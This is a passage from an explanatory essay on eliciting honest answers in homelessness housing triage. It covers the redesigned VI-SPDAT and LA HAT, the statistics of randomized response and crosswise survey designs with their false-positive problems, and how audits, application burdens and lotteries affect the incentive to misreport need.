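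CESTTRR measured accuracy only for the scoring. The team checked which clients in 71,747 VI-SPDAT assessments from 2015 to 2018 had a bad outcome in the next two years, such as a hospital stay, a jail booking or death. When a random client who had such an outcome was compared with a random client who did not, the old score ranked the first higher 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The new scoring raised that to 60%. It also cut the gap between how often the score missed vulnerable Black clients and vulnerable white clients from 5.9 percentage points to 0.7.

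These are real improvements, but they came from reweighting answers that clients gave to the old questions, in the old settings, with the omissions that the new form is meant to prevent. CESTTRR expects people to disclose more on the new form. If they do, the weights may no longer be quite right, because the team fitted them to people who were holding more back.

In 2022 and 2023, 18 case managers at nine agencies piloted the new form with 49 existing clients. Each client received 60 dollars, and the answers had no effect on housing. A researcher then interviewed the clients by telephone. About 98% said they had been comfortable with the process, and all of them said staff had treated them with dignity and respect. Of the 30 who remembered the old form, 55% thought the new one was better. The pilot could have shown whether people were more forthcoming, but it was designed for a different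 purpose, and the researchers did not keep the answers to the form.

So the pilot measured comfort, and even that comparison is biased toward the new form, because clients answered it with a case manager they already knew but may have been given the old form on their first day. One case manager, who had worked with two clients for over a year, said they had talked about things during the assessment that they had never mentioned before. Another said that yes-or-no questions let clients confirm something and stop there, while the old form had made some feel they had to overshare. Several said that questions on self-harm, drug use, HIV and violence on the street were still hard for clients.

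Los Angeles adopted the form anyway, as the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. Los Angeles County's *A Path to Equity* (2025) describes a plan to train staff during 2025 and let them switch to the tool as they finished. LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) shows that training sessions were still running in April 2026. The county also planned to evaluate how clients and assessors experience the tool and whether it scores people of colour more fairly.

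Scores alone will not show whether the redesign worked. If they rise, clients may be hiding less, the softer wording may be catching milder problems, or case managers may be getting better at preparing people. Comparing answers to the detention question with jail bookings, which CESTTRR had already linked to the old assessments, would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison would work best if the county made it while some staff were still using the old form.

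## Randomized response, and why it cannot decide individual cases

A housing office can promise Ana that it will limit what it does with her answers, but she has to trust it to keep that promise. Randomized response is a survey technique that requires less trust, because chance partly determines each answer and only the respondent knows the random outcome. Warner (1965) introduced it in *Randomized Response*, on the theory that people would be more willing to tell the truth if their answers revealed less, even to the interviewer. A researcher who collects enough of these answers can estimate how common a trait is in a group without learning who has it.

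The arithmetic below rules out randomized response for a form that asks about drinking, drug running and selling sex, despite its obvious appeal.

### Warner's spinner

The interviewer hands the respondent a spinner that lands on "I have the trait" with probability p and on "I do not have the trait" with probability 1 − p. (Here p is the spinner's setting, not the risk of exposure from the earlier inequality.) The respondent spins out of the interviewer's sight, then says yes if the statement is true of them and no if it is false. The interviewer hears the answer but never learns which statement it was about.

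Someone who has the trait says yes when the spinner lands on the first statement, which happens with probability p. Someone who lacks it says yes when the spinner lands on the other statement, which happens with probability 1 − p. If π is the share of the group with the trait, the expected share of yes answers, λ, is

λ = p × π + (1 − p) × (1 − π)

The researcher knows p and can count the yes answers, so π is the only unknown. Rearranging gives

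π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose a university team asks 1,000 homeless people about heavy drinking with the spinner set to p = 0.75, and 400 of them say yes. If nobody drank heavily, about 25% would still have said yes, because the spinner lands on "I do not drink heavily" a quarter of the time. The team subtracts those 25 points from the 40%, divides the remaining 15 points by 0.5, and concludes that 30% drink heavily. On average, the answers would come from these people:

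| | Say yes | Say no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink heavily | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Do not | 175 | 525 | 700 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Warner showed that the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many surveys, provided everyone follows the instructions. With p = 1 the method is just a direct question. With p = 0.5 half of all respondents say yes whatever the truth is, so the answers contain no information. Moving p closer to 0.5 protects respondents better but makes the estimate less precise.

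Warner also described a version in which the spinner determines whether the respondent makes a true or a false statement. The statistics are identical, but he thought it would feel quite different to respondents, and he left the question of which version would get more cooperation to experiments.

### The price in sample size

The spinner adds noise, and the variance of the estimate shows how much:

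variance = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

Here n is the number of respondents. The first term is the ordinary sampling error of any survey, and the second is the error added by the spinner. In the drinking example they are 0.21/n and 0.75/n, so most of the uncertainty comes from the spinner. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. To match the direct question's margin of error, the team would need about 4,600 people.

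Because the spinner's term doesn't depend on π, the method compares worst with direct questioning when the trait is rare. If only 10% of people drank heavily, the team would need more than nine times as many respondents as for a direct question.

Comparing Warner's method with an honest direct survey is unfair, since people do lie in direct surveys. He compared the two methods by their mean squared error, which counts both random error and bias. In one of his examples, 60% of people have the trait, and a tenth of those deny it when asked directly. The direct estimate is on average six percentage points too low, however large the sample. With 1,000 respondents and p = 0.7, the spinner's mean squared error is 0.4 times that of the direct question. With p = 0.6 it is 1.6 times as large, but with 2,000 respondents the spinner has the smaller error at that setting too.

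So the method is worth using for a big survey on a subject people lie about. But Warner's comparison assumes that everybody answers truthfully when using the spinner, and that assumption needs to be tested.

### Dice, house numbers and birthdays

Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues (1998) point out in *A comparison of randomized response, CASAQ, and direct questioning* that both of Warner's statements concern the same embarrassing subject, so respondents might suspect a mathematical trick for finding them out. Later designs are meant to seem less threatening and to waste fewer answers.

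In the forced-response design, the respondent rolls two dice in private. They must say yes if the total is 2, 3 or 4, say no if it is 11 or 12, and answer truthfully if it is anything from 5 to 10. The expected share of yes answers is 1/6 + (3/4) × π, which the researcher again solves for π. Lensvelt-Mulders, van der Heijden and colleagues (2006), in *A validation of a computer-assisted randomized response survey*, used this design with virtual dice to ask people on disability benefit in the Netherlands whether they had broken the rules. People tend to underestimate how often they will roll between 5 and 10, so they feel safer than they are. A weakness of the design is that some respondents refuse to say yes to something they have not done, even when the roll requires it.

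The unrelated-question design replaces the forced answers with a harmless question. In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) had respondents think of an acquaintance's house number. If the number began with a digit from 1 to 5, they answered the sensitive question. Otherwise they answered a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in the first half of the year. Low first digits are more common than high ones, so about 78% of people get the sensitive question.

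In a design by Kuk, the respondent names a colour instead of saying "yes". The respondent draws a card from each of two stacks, one mostly red and the other mostly black. If the true answer is yes, they name the colour of the left card, and if it is no, they name the colour of the right card.

The crosswise model, which Yu, Tian and Tang proposed in 2008, needs no dice or cards. The respondent reads two questions, such as "Have you ever been arrested?" and "Is your mother's birthday in January, February or March?", and reports only whether the answers are the same or different. About a quarter of mothers were born in those months, so p is 0.25, and Warner's formula applies with λ as the share who answer "same". Neither reply looks incriminating and nobody has to say anything false, which helps explain why this variant became popular.

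In a list experiment, half the sample reports how many statements on a harmless list are true of them. The other half does the same for that list with the sensitive statement added. The difference between the two averages estimates how common the sensitive trait is.

### What one answer gives away

Before the 1,000 people in the spinner example answered, the team would have put each person's chance of being a heavy drinker at 30%. Of the 400 who said yes, 225 (56%) drink heavily, compared with 75 (12.5%) of the 600 who said no.

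A yes multiplies the odds that someone has the trait by p/(1 − p), and a no divides them by the same factor. With p = 0.75 the factor is 3, so odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 7 after a yes and 1 to 7 after a no.

Computer scientists now express the same limit through local differential privacy. A way of collecting data has a privacy loss of ε if no answer is more than e^ε times as likely to come from one person as from another, whatever their true answers are. "Local" means that the noise is added before the answer leaves the respondent, so the guarantee holds even if the agency is careless, a court orders disclosure or someone steals the database. For Warner's spinner at p = 0.75, the largest ratio is 3, so the privacy loss is ln 3, or about 1.1. *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data* (2025) treats Warner's design and several of its successors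 in this framework.

The table compares the designs for a trait that 30% of people have. The "telling" answer is the one that raises the odds that the respondent has the trait, which is "yes", "red" or, in the crosswise model, "different". The crosswise row assumes that 16% answer yes when asked whether their birthday is in January or February, and the house-number row assumes that half answer yes to the harmless question.

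| Design | Chance of the trait after the telling answer | After the other answer | Respondents needed, against an honest direct question | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinner, p = 0.75 | 56% | 12.5% | 4.6 times | 1.1 |
| Cards, 80% and 20% red | 63% | 10% | 3.1 times | 1.4 |
| Crosswise, birthday | 69% | 8% | 2.4 times | 1.6 |
| Unrelated question, house number | 77% | 5% | 1.8 times | 2.1 |
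| Forced response, two dice | 70% | 4% | 2.0 times | 2.3 |
| Direct question, answered honestly | 100% | 0% | 1 | No limit |

Designs that need fewer respondents generally reveal more about each one. The dice design reveals the most, because of its "no" answers. A heavy drinker says "no" only on an 11 or 12, so someone who doesn't drink heavily is ten times as likely to say it. This rarely does harm, since few people mind others thinking they don't drink heavily, but it matters where "no" is the damaging answer.

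### Why the office can't hand out homes this way

Suppose the team's 1,000 respondents are applicants for 300 homes, and the 300 heavy drinkers among them are the ones who qualify. The office gives every applicant a spinner and draws lots among the 400 who say yes. If everyone follows the instructions, about 169 homes go to people who qualify and 131 to people who don't. Drawing lots among all 1,000 applicants would give about 90 homes to people who qualify, so the answers do help on average. But the spinner excludes 75 people who qualify from the draw, so Ana could do exactly as the worker asked and still have a one in four chance of being left out.

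The office could make the answers more reliable by asking Ana to spin several times. If she said yes on all three of three spins, the probability that she drinks heavily would rise from 30% to 92%. The worker could then rank her, or report her drinking to anyone, with some confidence. Privacy losses add up across answers, so the total loss would be 3.3 instead of 1.1. Another design would not solve this, because the office needs to know whether Ana drinks heavily, which is what the spinner is meant to hide.

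All this assumes that applicants follow the instructions, and they would have good reason not to. Randomized response reduces the shame or danger of an admission, which keeps Ana quiet, but it doesn't reduce the benefit of claiming need, which makes Dev exaggerate. In the earlier example, where the agency caught one liar in ten, people gained by lying if their moral cost was below 43 units. No one can catch a false yes when the spinner is hidden, so that threshold rises to 50. The moral cost may well fall too, since a liar can tell himself that the spinner might have called for a yes anyway.

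If answering yes wins a home, it makes sense to say yes wherever the spinner lands. This is true for Ana as well as Dev, because following the rules would cut her chances by a quarter. Once everybody does this, λ is 1 and the formula gives an estimate that 150% of applicants drink heavily. The office would know that people had ignored the spinner but could not find out which of them had. Audits and other rules that make honesty the better choice depend on being able to show that a particular answer was false, and randomized response destroys that evidence.

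### Does protection make people honest?

The method is more likely to work in an anonymous survey, where nobody gains by answering yes. Direct questions can produce large errors there. Zhou (2019) cites a 2011 Mississippi vote on a "personhood" amendment, where a direct question underestimated the No vote by more than 20 percentage points. Even so, Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015) found surprisingly few applications of the method when they reviewed the standard designs in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, half a century after Warner.

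The best-known evidence for randomized response is *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004), which pooled six studies in which researchers already knew that every respondent had the trait. On average, 38% of answers were wrong under randomized response and 49% under other methods. An 11-point gain would be worthwhile, but this estimate is less reliable than it looks. The 49% appears to be a plain average of the error rates for four methods, which ranged from 42% for face-to-face interviews to 62% for computer questionnaires, and the 62% came from one study. Compared with face-to-face interviews, the gain is only 4 points, and the 38% and 42% each have a standard error of about 10 points. Randomized response also did worse than a face-to-face interview in two of the five studies that compared methods directly.

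The study with the biggest gap between direct questioning and randomized response is also the one closest to the situation of a benefits office. Van der Heijden and colleagues interviewed people in three Dutch cities whom the authorities had already caught and penalised for benefit fraud. The interviewers didn't know this, and the respondents didn't know that the researchers would find out. Many respondents had little education, and relatively many were not native speakers of Dutch, which made this a much harder test than the usual student sample. When asked directly, face to face or on a computer, 19% to 25% admitted the fraud, compared with 46% using Kuk's cards and 49% using the dice.

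This is the strongest evidence for the method, but everyone in the study was guilty, so it could not show whether confused answers produce false confessions. If every respondent had answered at random, the estimated admission rate would have been 50% with the cards and 44% with the dice. It seems unlikely that nearly everyone was guessing, since trained interviewers explained the procedure, but the results are uncomfortably close to those rates, and a sample of only guilty people can't rule guessing out.

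### Why a higher estimate may not be a truer one

Most tests of these techniques have no records to check answers against. Researchers question half of a sample directly and half through the technique, and they treat a higher estimate as more accurate. This "more is better" assumption fails if there are false positives, people the survey wrongly counts as having the trait, such as those who pressed the wrong key in the earlier example of a recorded interview.

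Guessing has the same effect. Suppose 10% of a group use drugs, and 6% admit it when asked directly. In the crosswise model, suppose one respondent in five ignores the instructions and ticks "same" or "different" at random, while the rest are no more honest than before. The random fifth look like a group in which half use drugs, so the estimate is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14.8%. This is more than double the direct figure, and a researcher who assumed that higher estimates are more accurate would report a great success, although nobody had become more honest.

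Höglinger and Jann built a test that can tell the two apart. They analysed answers from 6,152 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Each person played one of two dice games for a two-dollar bonus. In one, players privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right, so they could cheat without any risk. Chance alone makes one prediction in six correct, so the researchers could estimate that about 25% had cheated. In the other, players won by rolling a six on a digital die that the researchers could track, and about 5% cheated. The survey then asked players whether they had reported honestly, either directly or through forced response, an unrelated question or the crosswise model.

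In the prediction game, 10% of the cheats admitted it when asked directly. Forced response did no better, and the unrelated question, at 15%, was not clearly better. The crosswise model counted 28% of the cheats correctly, but it also counted about 11% of the honest players as cheats. Because three-quarters of the sample were honest, slightly more of the "admissions" came from honest players than from real cheats. The model's overall estimate of about 15% was still the closest to the truth, so anyone comparing only the totals would have judged it the best method. As in the invented housing queue, errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out.

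In the other game, the crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points, again because of false positives. Direct questioning got 71% of the cheats to admit it, while the techniques got fewer, only 41% in one case. These differences could be due to chance, but Höglinger and Jann suggest an explanation that matters for triage. Players who were asked directly could see that a denial might be checked against the die, while those using a technique could deny cheating without risk. Deniability may have helped people lie, even though they had nothing to gain beyond saving face.

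None of the three techniques beat the direct question in either game. Cheating at dice for two dollars is not much like hiding a drug habit from a caseworker, and Höglinger and Jann doubt how far the result applies to other questions and populations. But Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) also found false positives in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel about things that almost nobody in Germany has experienced. According to the crosswise model, 8% had received a donated organ and 5% had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Of the more than 500 people asked directly, none reported a transplant and two reported the disease.

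Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, repeated the exercise with 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss panel. The crosswise estimates for three such conditions ranged from about 5% to 15%. List experiments did better, with one false positive in six tests. Carelessness explained part of the problem, at least in Switzerland, where 58% of the crosswise group spent less than half a minute on the instructions. The harmless questions also contributed. About 20% of mothers should have a birthday in the first six days of a month, but about 27% of the students said that theirs did. When Wolter and Diekmann used the measured rates in the formula instead of the theoretical ones, the students' false positives were no longer distinguishable from zero, while the Swiss ones shrank but did not disappear.

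Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, separated honesty from guessing without checking anyone's records by asking about giving blood, which is admired but rare. If the crosswise model makes people more honest, fewer should claim to be donors, whereas random ticking should push the figure up towards 50%. In a survey of residents of Konstanz, Germany, 11% claimed to have given blood when asked directly and 22% did so through the crosswise model. Red Cross data suggest that the true figure is below 4%. People who had seen the format in earlier years did no better than newcomers, so Walzenbach and Hinz doubt that its difficulty is the whole problem. They suspect that such an odd question makes people worry about privacy when they hadn't before.

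*Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (2021) reviewed 45 studies and called the model a valuable and promising tool for studying populations, but 39 of those studies assumed that higher estimates are more accurate. *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* (Schnell and Thomas, 2021) covered 141 questions and found that the model's estimates were on average 4.9 percentage points higher than those from direct questions. For a rare trait, a gap of that size could arise if only about one respondent in ten ticked at random.

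One of their findings does count against guessing as the full explanation. The gap was larger among highly educated groups such as students, who ought to be the least confused. So the technique may well work for some people, but this finding offers little reassurance about using it with people who are exhausted, ill or reading in a second language. A World Bank evaluator who had tried such methods in fieldwork concluded that they will almost certainly produce different answers from direct questions, but may not produce more valid ones.

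### A side survey of the queue

A housing agency could use an estimate of how much its applicants hide or exaggerate as a group. Someone outside the agency would survey recent applicants anonymously, with no effect on anyone's place. The Dutch surveys of people on benefits are a working model. Disability benefit recipients answered eight questions about undeclared income and other rule-breaking, in 850 home interviews and 874 online questionnaires, and the two methods gave similar results.

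Suppose 18% of applicants admit heavy drinking on the housing form, and the anonymous survey puts the true figure at 30%. If nobody claims falsely, 12 of every 82 applicants who say no are hiding a problem, or about 15%. The agency could then give each no 0.15 of a point instead of zero, much as Martinelli proposed giving less weight to Mexican families who said they had no vehicle.

The 12-point gap, however, is only the difference between the number of applicants who hid their drinking and the number who falsely claimed to drink. It would be the same if 17 applicants in 100 hid their drinking and 5 falsely claimed to drink as if 12 hid it and none made a false claim. It would be better to ask about misreporting directly, with one question on whether the person left a problem off the housing form and another on whether they described any problem as worse than it was. If many applicants left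 things out and few exaggerated, the agency would know to spend money on better interviews before spending it on checks.

Randomized response needs large samples. If 5% of applicants exaggerate, a spinner survey of 1,000 people would have a margin of error of about 5.5 points, too wide to show whether exaggeration was common or non-existent. Getting the margin down to 2 points would take about 7,700 people, more than many local offices could find, though a state or national programme might manage it. Even then, if a tenth of respondents answered at random, the estimate would rise by about 4.5 points, nearly doubling.

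The survey could include a question to which practically nobody should say yes, as Höglinger and Diekmann did, to show how many false positives the method produces in that population. It should also ask some people directly and others through randomized response. Direct questions may work just as well, because the survey is anonymous anyway, and they need far fewer respondents. With either method, the hard part is convincing applicants that the survey is separate from the queue for help. Indonesian households seem to have hidden televisions from a survey that could not affect their benefits, and a spinner would not have helped if they doubted who was asking.

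Like Martinelli's weights, this kind of calibration would not help staff tell applicants apart. If answering no to the drinking question becomes worth 0.15 of a point, Ana gains 0.15, and so does every applicant who said no because they don't drink.

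## Audits, application costs and lotteries

Giving every "no" on the drinking question 0.15 of a point leaves Dev with as much to gain from exaggerating as before. An office can instead try to reduce what applicants gain from false answers. A rule is incentive compatible if no applicant expects to gain by answering falsely under it. Most such rules check some of the answers, make people spend time or effort to apply, or leave part of the decision to chance.

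### When nobody checks

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an office that knows some facts about each applicant from its files and has to ask for the rest. Das mentions reports of false answers in Los Angeles homelessness services as an example of the problem. In the model, the office publishes its scoring rule, as OrgCode did, before applicants decide what to say. Each applicant values a home at 1, knows roughly what the others are like, and loses nothing by lying unless caught.

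If the office never checks, a fixed scoring rule is incentive compatible only if it ignores everything applicants say about themselves. Suppose a yes to the drinking question could lift someone into the group that gets homes. A person with the same file who does not drink could then get a home by also saying yes, with no penalty for lying. The office can remove that incentive only by scoring yes and no alike, and the same is true of every other question whose answer it can't observe. The VI-SPDAT would then score little more than the applicant's age and where the outreach worker found them sleeping.

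An office that took this literally would have to draw lots or go by waiting time. Das lists both among the ways institutions have long shared out scarce goods. Nobody gains by lying in a lottery, but a lottery may still be much worse than a rule that many people cheat, because it does badly by people in severe need. In the earlier example with 20 places and 100 applicants, a draw among everyone served 4 of the 20 severe cases on average, while asking people about their need served 10 even when a quarter of the other 80 lied.

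### How many audits it takes

Now suppose the office audits some of the people who are about to receive homes. If it finds a false answer, the applicant loses the home and pays a penalty c, measured in units of what the home is worth. (In the earlier inequality, c was the chance of getting caught.) With k homes and B audits spread evenly over the k winners, each winner has a B/k chance of an audit. A liar who gets into the winning group keeps the home with probability 1 − B/k and pays c with probability B/k, so the lie is worth

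(1 − B/k) − c × B/k = 1 − (1 + c) × B/k

Lying doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which means

(1 + c) × B/k ≥ 1

For 100 homes, the office needs 100 audits if caught liars only lose the home, 50 if they also pay a penalty equal to the home's value (c = 1), and 25 if the penalty is three times that value (c = 3). With no penalty, a caught liar is no worse off than an honest person who had no chance of getting a home, so the office has to check every winner. The agency in the earlier example, which fined liars a fifth of what the help was worth, would need 84 audits.

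These audit numbers are enough to deter someone who has no scruples about lying and would never win a home by answering honestly. Fewer audits would deter most people. If lying feels as bad to someone as losing 40% of a home's value, the agency with the small fine could deter them with 50 audits instead of 84. The office can also skip winners whose files alone would have won them a home, since their answers made no difference. If 40 of the 100 winners are in this group, auditing 30 of the other 60 is enough when c = 1.

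The calculation leaves a loophole. Estornell and colleagues ask whether one person could gain by lying when everyone else is honest, so nobody else fails an audit. If several people lie, someone could exaggerate just enough to rank 101st, escape the audits, and move up when a winner fails. An office should therefore audit replacements at the same rate as the original winners.

### A line on the scale or a fixed number of homes

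Suppose an office helps everyone who scores 8 or more, however many that is. Someone whose true score is below 8 would get the same help from a successful lie whether they claimed 8, 9 or 15, so the office should use the same audit rate for every claim that could be false. If it audited claims of 15 more often than claims of 8, liars would claim 8. Estornell and colleagues prove that no other audit plan leaves less incentive to lie.

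With a fixed number of homes, the score an applicant needs depends on who else applies. Claiming 9 might win a home one month and not the next, while claiming 17 would nearly always win. Some lies therefore gain more than others, and the best audit plan may leave some winners unaudited because people would gain little by lying to get those winners' scores. To find that plan, the office would have to work out how each possible claim would fare against every possible set of rivals. Estornell and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard even with four applicants, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case as the form gets longer.

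This difficulty mainly affects offices with small audit budgets, which have the most reason to want to aim their audits well. Compared with the best plan, auditing winners at random raises the maximum gain from lying by at most 1 − (1 + c)B/k. The difference is zero once the office can do enough audits to meet the condition above. With 30 audits for 100 homes and c = 1, it could be as much as 0.4 of a home.

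### What audits do to honest applicants

Under the formula, harsh penalties save money by reducing the number of audits from 100 to 25. But someone who sleeps outdoors can't pay a fine worth one home, let alone three, so the threat of such a fine wouldn't deter them from lying. The office could instead bar liars from the queue for a few years. Ben would lose a lot if an audit failed him, but Carla and Dev would lose much less, because their true scores would probably not have won them a home anyway.

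Honest people can also fail audits. Estornell and colleagues count any difference between an answer and the truth as a lie, but applicants sometimes forget or misunderstand. In Vancouver, 9% of homeless participants reported an emergency visit that did not appear in the records. If an audit covers five answers and each has a 4% chance of an innocent mismatch, nearly one honest person in five will fail. The table shows the effect on 100 honest winners in an office that audits just enough to remove the incentive to lie.

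| Penalty | Audits | Honest winners who fail | What each of them loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | The home |
| As much as the home is worth | 50 | 10 | The home and its value again |
| Three times what the home is worth | 25 | 5 | The home and three times its value |

In every row, honest applicants together lose the equivalent of 20 homes. A harsher penalty reduces the office's work but concentrates the loss on fewer people.

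The office could spare some of them by ignoring mismatches that did not raise the applicant's score. Without that exception, the rule would punish Ana for leaving out her drinking just as it punishes Dev for inventing problems. Even with it, audits would seldom help her, because the office audits winners and her reported score of 5 is usually too low to win. In the invented queue of four, catching both Carla and Dev would get Ben and Ana their homes, but only because nobody else was waiting. One more honest applicant with a score of 6 would have gotten the home instead of Ana.

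An audit can confirm a hospital stay, but it can't usually confirm that someone is afraid of a former partner. If audits expose only a share d of false answers, the condition becomes d × (1 + c) × B/k ≥ 1. When d is a half, people gain by lying even if the office checks every winner, unless the penalty is at least as large as the home's value. When d is zero, audits don't help, and the office has to choose between trusting the answer and ignoring it. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) makes a similar point about household spending. Governments often want to base benefits on spending but know it only from what people report, and using those reports to decide who gets benefits would lead people to understate their means.

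People who plan to answer honestly may also stay away because they fear the audit itself. Estornell and colleagues suggest that caseworkers could interview people who know the applicant about the applicant's behaviour, drinking or drug use. For Ana, those people include the man who beat her and the person who takes her money at the camp. The mother who drinks kept quiet when she saw a 5% chance that child-protection services would hear about it. If caseworkers were to ask her neighbours, she might put the chance at 10%, and her expected loss would be twice what she could gain by speaking up. An office could reduce the harm by telling applicants in advance whom it might contact and letting them rule people out, although Dev would then rule out anyone who knew too much.

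### Making people apply in person

An office can also discourage unfounded claims before it asks any questions, by making help burdensome or unpleasant to get. American work relief in the 1930s required manual labour, as India's rural employment guarantee does now, and some food programmes offer plain food that better-off people would rather not eat. Economists call these burdens ordeals. In the simplest theory, the burden is time spent waiting. Time is worth more to people who earn more, so better-off people stay away, and a longer wait keeps away more of them.

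Alatas and colleagues (2013) give several reasons why application costs might fail to direct help to the poor. Losing a day's pay hurts more in a family that has no savings and can't borrow. The poor may also travel more slowly. Suppose a poor applicant earns 50 cents an hour and walks at 5 kilometres an hour, while a better-off one earns a dollar an hour and pays a flat 75 cents for a bus that goes at 30. Moving the office from 5 to 7.5 kilometres away costs the poor applicant another 25 cents in time and the better-off one only about 8. People also have private reasons for not applying, so a longer trip deters those who were already close to giving up, and many of them may be poor.

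Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Targeting*, tested the idea with the Indonesian government in 400 villages, using a programme that pays families about 130 dollars a year for six years and is meant for roughly the poorest 5%. Officials decide who qualifies using a proxy-means test of about 30 easily observed facts, such as the type of roof. In half the villages, officials listed likely households, interviewed them at home and enrolled those who passed, as they usually did. In the other half, households had to travel to a registration site, wait, and take the same test there. Facilitators had first held meetings to explain that the programme was for the very poor, give examples of the questions, and warn that officials would check the answers. Applying cost the average household about 1.70 dollars in time and fares.

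| Household's place in the spending distribution | Share who applied |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile (very poor) | 61% |
| Middle | 39% |
| 75th percentile | 21% |
| 95th percentile | 10% |

Among the poorest 5%, 16% received benefits in the villages where people had to apply, compared with 7% in the other villages. Among the better-off half of the population, none of whom should have received benefits, the figures were 1% and 2.5%. Recipients in the application villages spent 21% less per head than recipients elsewhere. That estimate rests on only 159 recipients, and when recipients are compared within the same small areas, the gap falls to 11%, which could be due to chance. In a larger follow-up sample, the gap was 18% to 19%.

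The researchers also varied the distance to registration sites. Sites about 1.6 kilometres closer drew 15% more applicants, but there was no detectable difference in how poor those applicants were. So the size of the burden was not the main reason richer households applied less often. Alatas and colleagues conclude that better-off households did not apply because they expected to fail the test. A household in the middle of the distribution had only a 3.6% chance of passing, and when the chance is that low, even a small burden can deter people from applying.

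In the fitted model, about half of households judged their chances by how well off they were overall rather than by the possessions the test counted. This improved the targeting, because some fairly comfortable families own few of those possessions and might have applied and qualified if they had known that was what counted. Telling everyone exactly how the test worked could therefore have made the targeting worse.

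The filter also relied on audits. Of the households that passed the interview, officials accepted 37% without a visit because an earlier census had also found them very poor. They repeated the test at home for the rest, and only about 68% passed. The 2013 paper attributes the failures to substantial under-reporting of assets. Officials checked everyone whose poverty they had not already confirmed, which is as thorough as the audit condition requires when liars lose nothing but the help. People still had little reason not to try, because a failed attempt wasted only a morning.

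Even so, 84% of the poorest 5% got nothing when households had to apply. Applications did better partly because the government's own lists had gaps. When Alatas and colleagues simulated interviewing every household, fewer of the very poorest missed out than with applications, but more families who were better off got in.

Application costs would probably do less good in a housing office. Dev is homeless too, and his time is worth no more than Ana's, so a longer wait would deter him only if he expected an audit to catch him. Ana is depressed and drinking, so she would find a second appointment harder to keep than he would.

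### Drawing lots near the line

Even when nobody checks, exaggerating usually burdens applicants, who may have to get a letter, learn what to say or bear the discomfort of lying. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, asked how an office should share out scarce help when each step of exaggeration adds to that burden. One of their examples is public housing, where US government auditors reported in 2005 that applicants had understated their incomes and hidden assets.

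Suppose an office has 30 homes for 60 applicants, ten at each true score from 5 to 10, and exaggerating by one point costs an applicant a quarter of what a home is worth. The homes should go to the 30 people with scores of 8 or more. But if the office sets the cutoff at 8, someone with a 7 can claim one extra point and have a good chance of a home for a quarter of its value. When too many people do this, the office has to raise the cutoff until people with true scores below 8 give up. This happens at 11, because the four extra points would cost someone with a 7 as much as the home is worth. But people with true scores of 8, 9 and 10 then have to exaggerate to get a home.

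The office could instead hold a lottery in which each applicant's chance depends on their score. The table compares the two methods, with the value of a home set at 1.

| True score | Gets a home with the line at 11 | Cost of the added points | Left after that cost | Chance of a home in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | No | 0 | 0 | 12.5% |
| 7 | No | 0 | 0 | 37.5% |
| 8 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
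| 9 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 87.5% |
| 10 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.75 | 100% |

With the line at 11, the right people get homes but spend the equivalent of 15 homes on exaggerating. In the draw, an extra point raises anyone's chance by at most 25 percentage points, which is no more than the point costs, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The draw still gives out 30 homes on average, and everyone with a score of 6 or more is better off. However, about 5 of the 30 homes go to people with scores of 6 or 7, and the average score of the people housed falls from 9 to 8.75.

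Li and Qiu prove that whenever many people compete for a number of places that grows with the number of applicants, the office does best to draw lots among people close to the cut-off and treat clear cases at both ends as it would without a lottery. People near the cut-off differ little in need, so choosing among them at random does little harm, but they have the strongest incentive to exaggerate. The draw should remove that incentive entirely, because a draw that only reduces exaggeration is never the best choice. Li and Qiu cite a study of Turkish college admissions in which assigning seats at random to lower-scoring students reduced stress among students overall.

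In this model, the draw reduces the effort applicants waste. It does not improve targeting, because each point of exaggeration takes everyone the same effort, so the neediest can always claim more points than the rest and exaggeration never changes who wins. An office that cared only about housing the neediest people would keep the line at 11.

In real queues, exaggerating is easier for some people than for others, as it was for the Bristol patients who knew the right phrases. If claiming an extra point is as bad for Dev as losing 0.05 of a home, and as bad for most people as losing 0.25, a cutoff of 11 points no longer keeps him out, because claiming six extra points is only as bad for him as losing 0.30. The draw would not stop him exaggerating either. Li and Qiu leave open whether drawing lots is still best when people differ in their ability to misrepresent themselves.

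If exaggerating costs everyone little, the lottery has to include many more people. At a cost of 0.05 per point, an applicant's chance could rise by only five percentage points for each point scored. Going from no chance to certainty would take 20 points, and the VI-SPDAT has only 17. If exaggerating cost nothing, every score would have to carry the same chance, as Estornell and colleagues found for an office that never checks answers.

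A draw also helps some people who under-report. Ben, who reported 7 instead of 9, gets nothing with a cutoff of 8 but has a 37.5% chance in the draw. Ana, who reported 5, has no chance either way.

### Help that comes in portions

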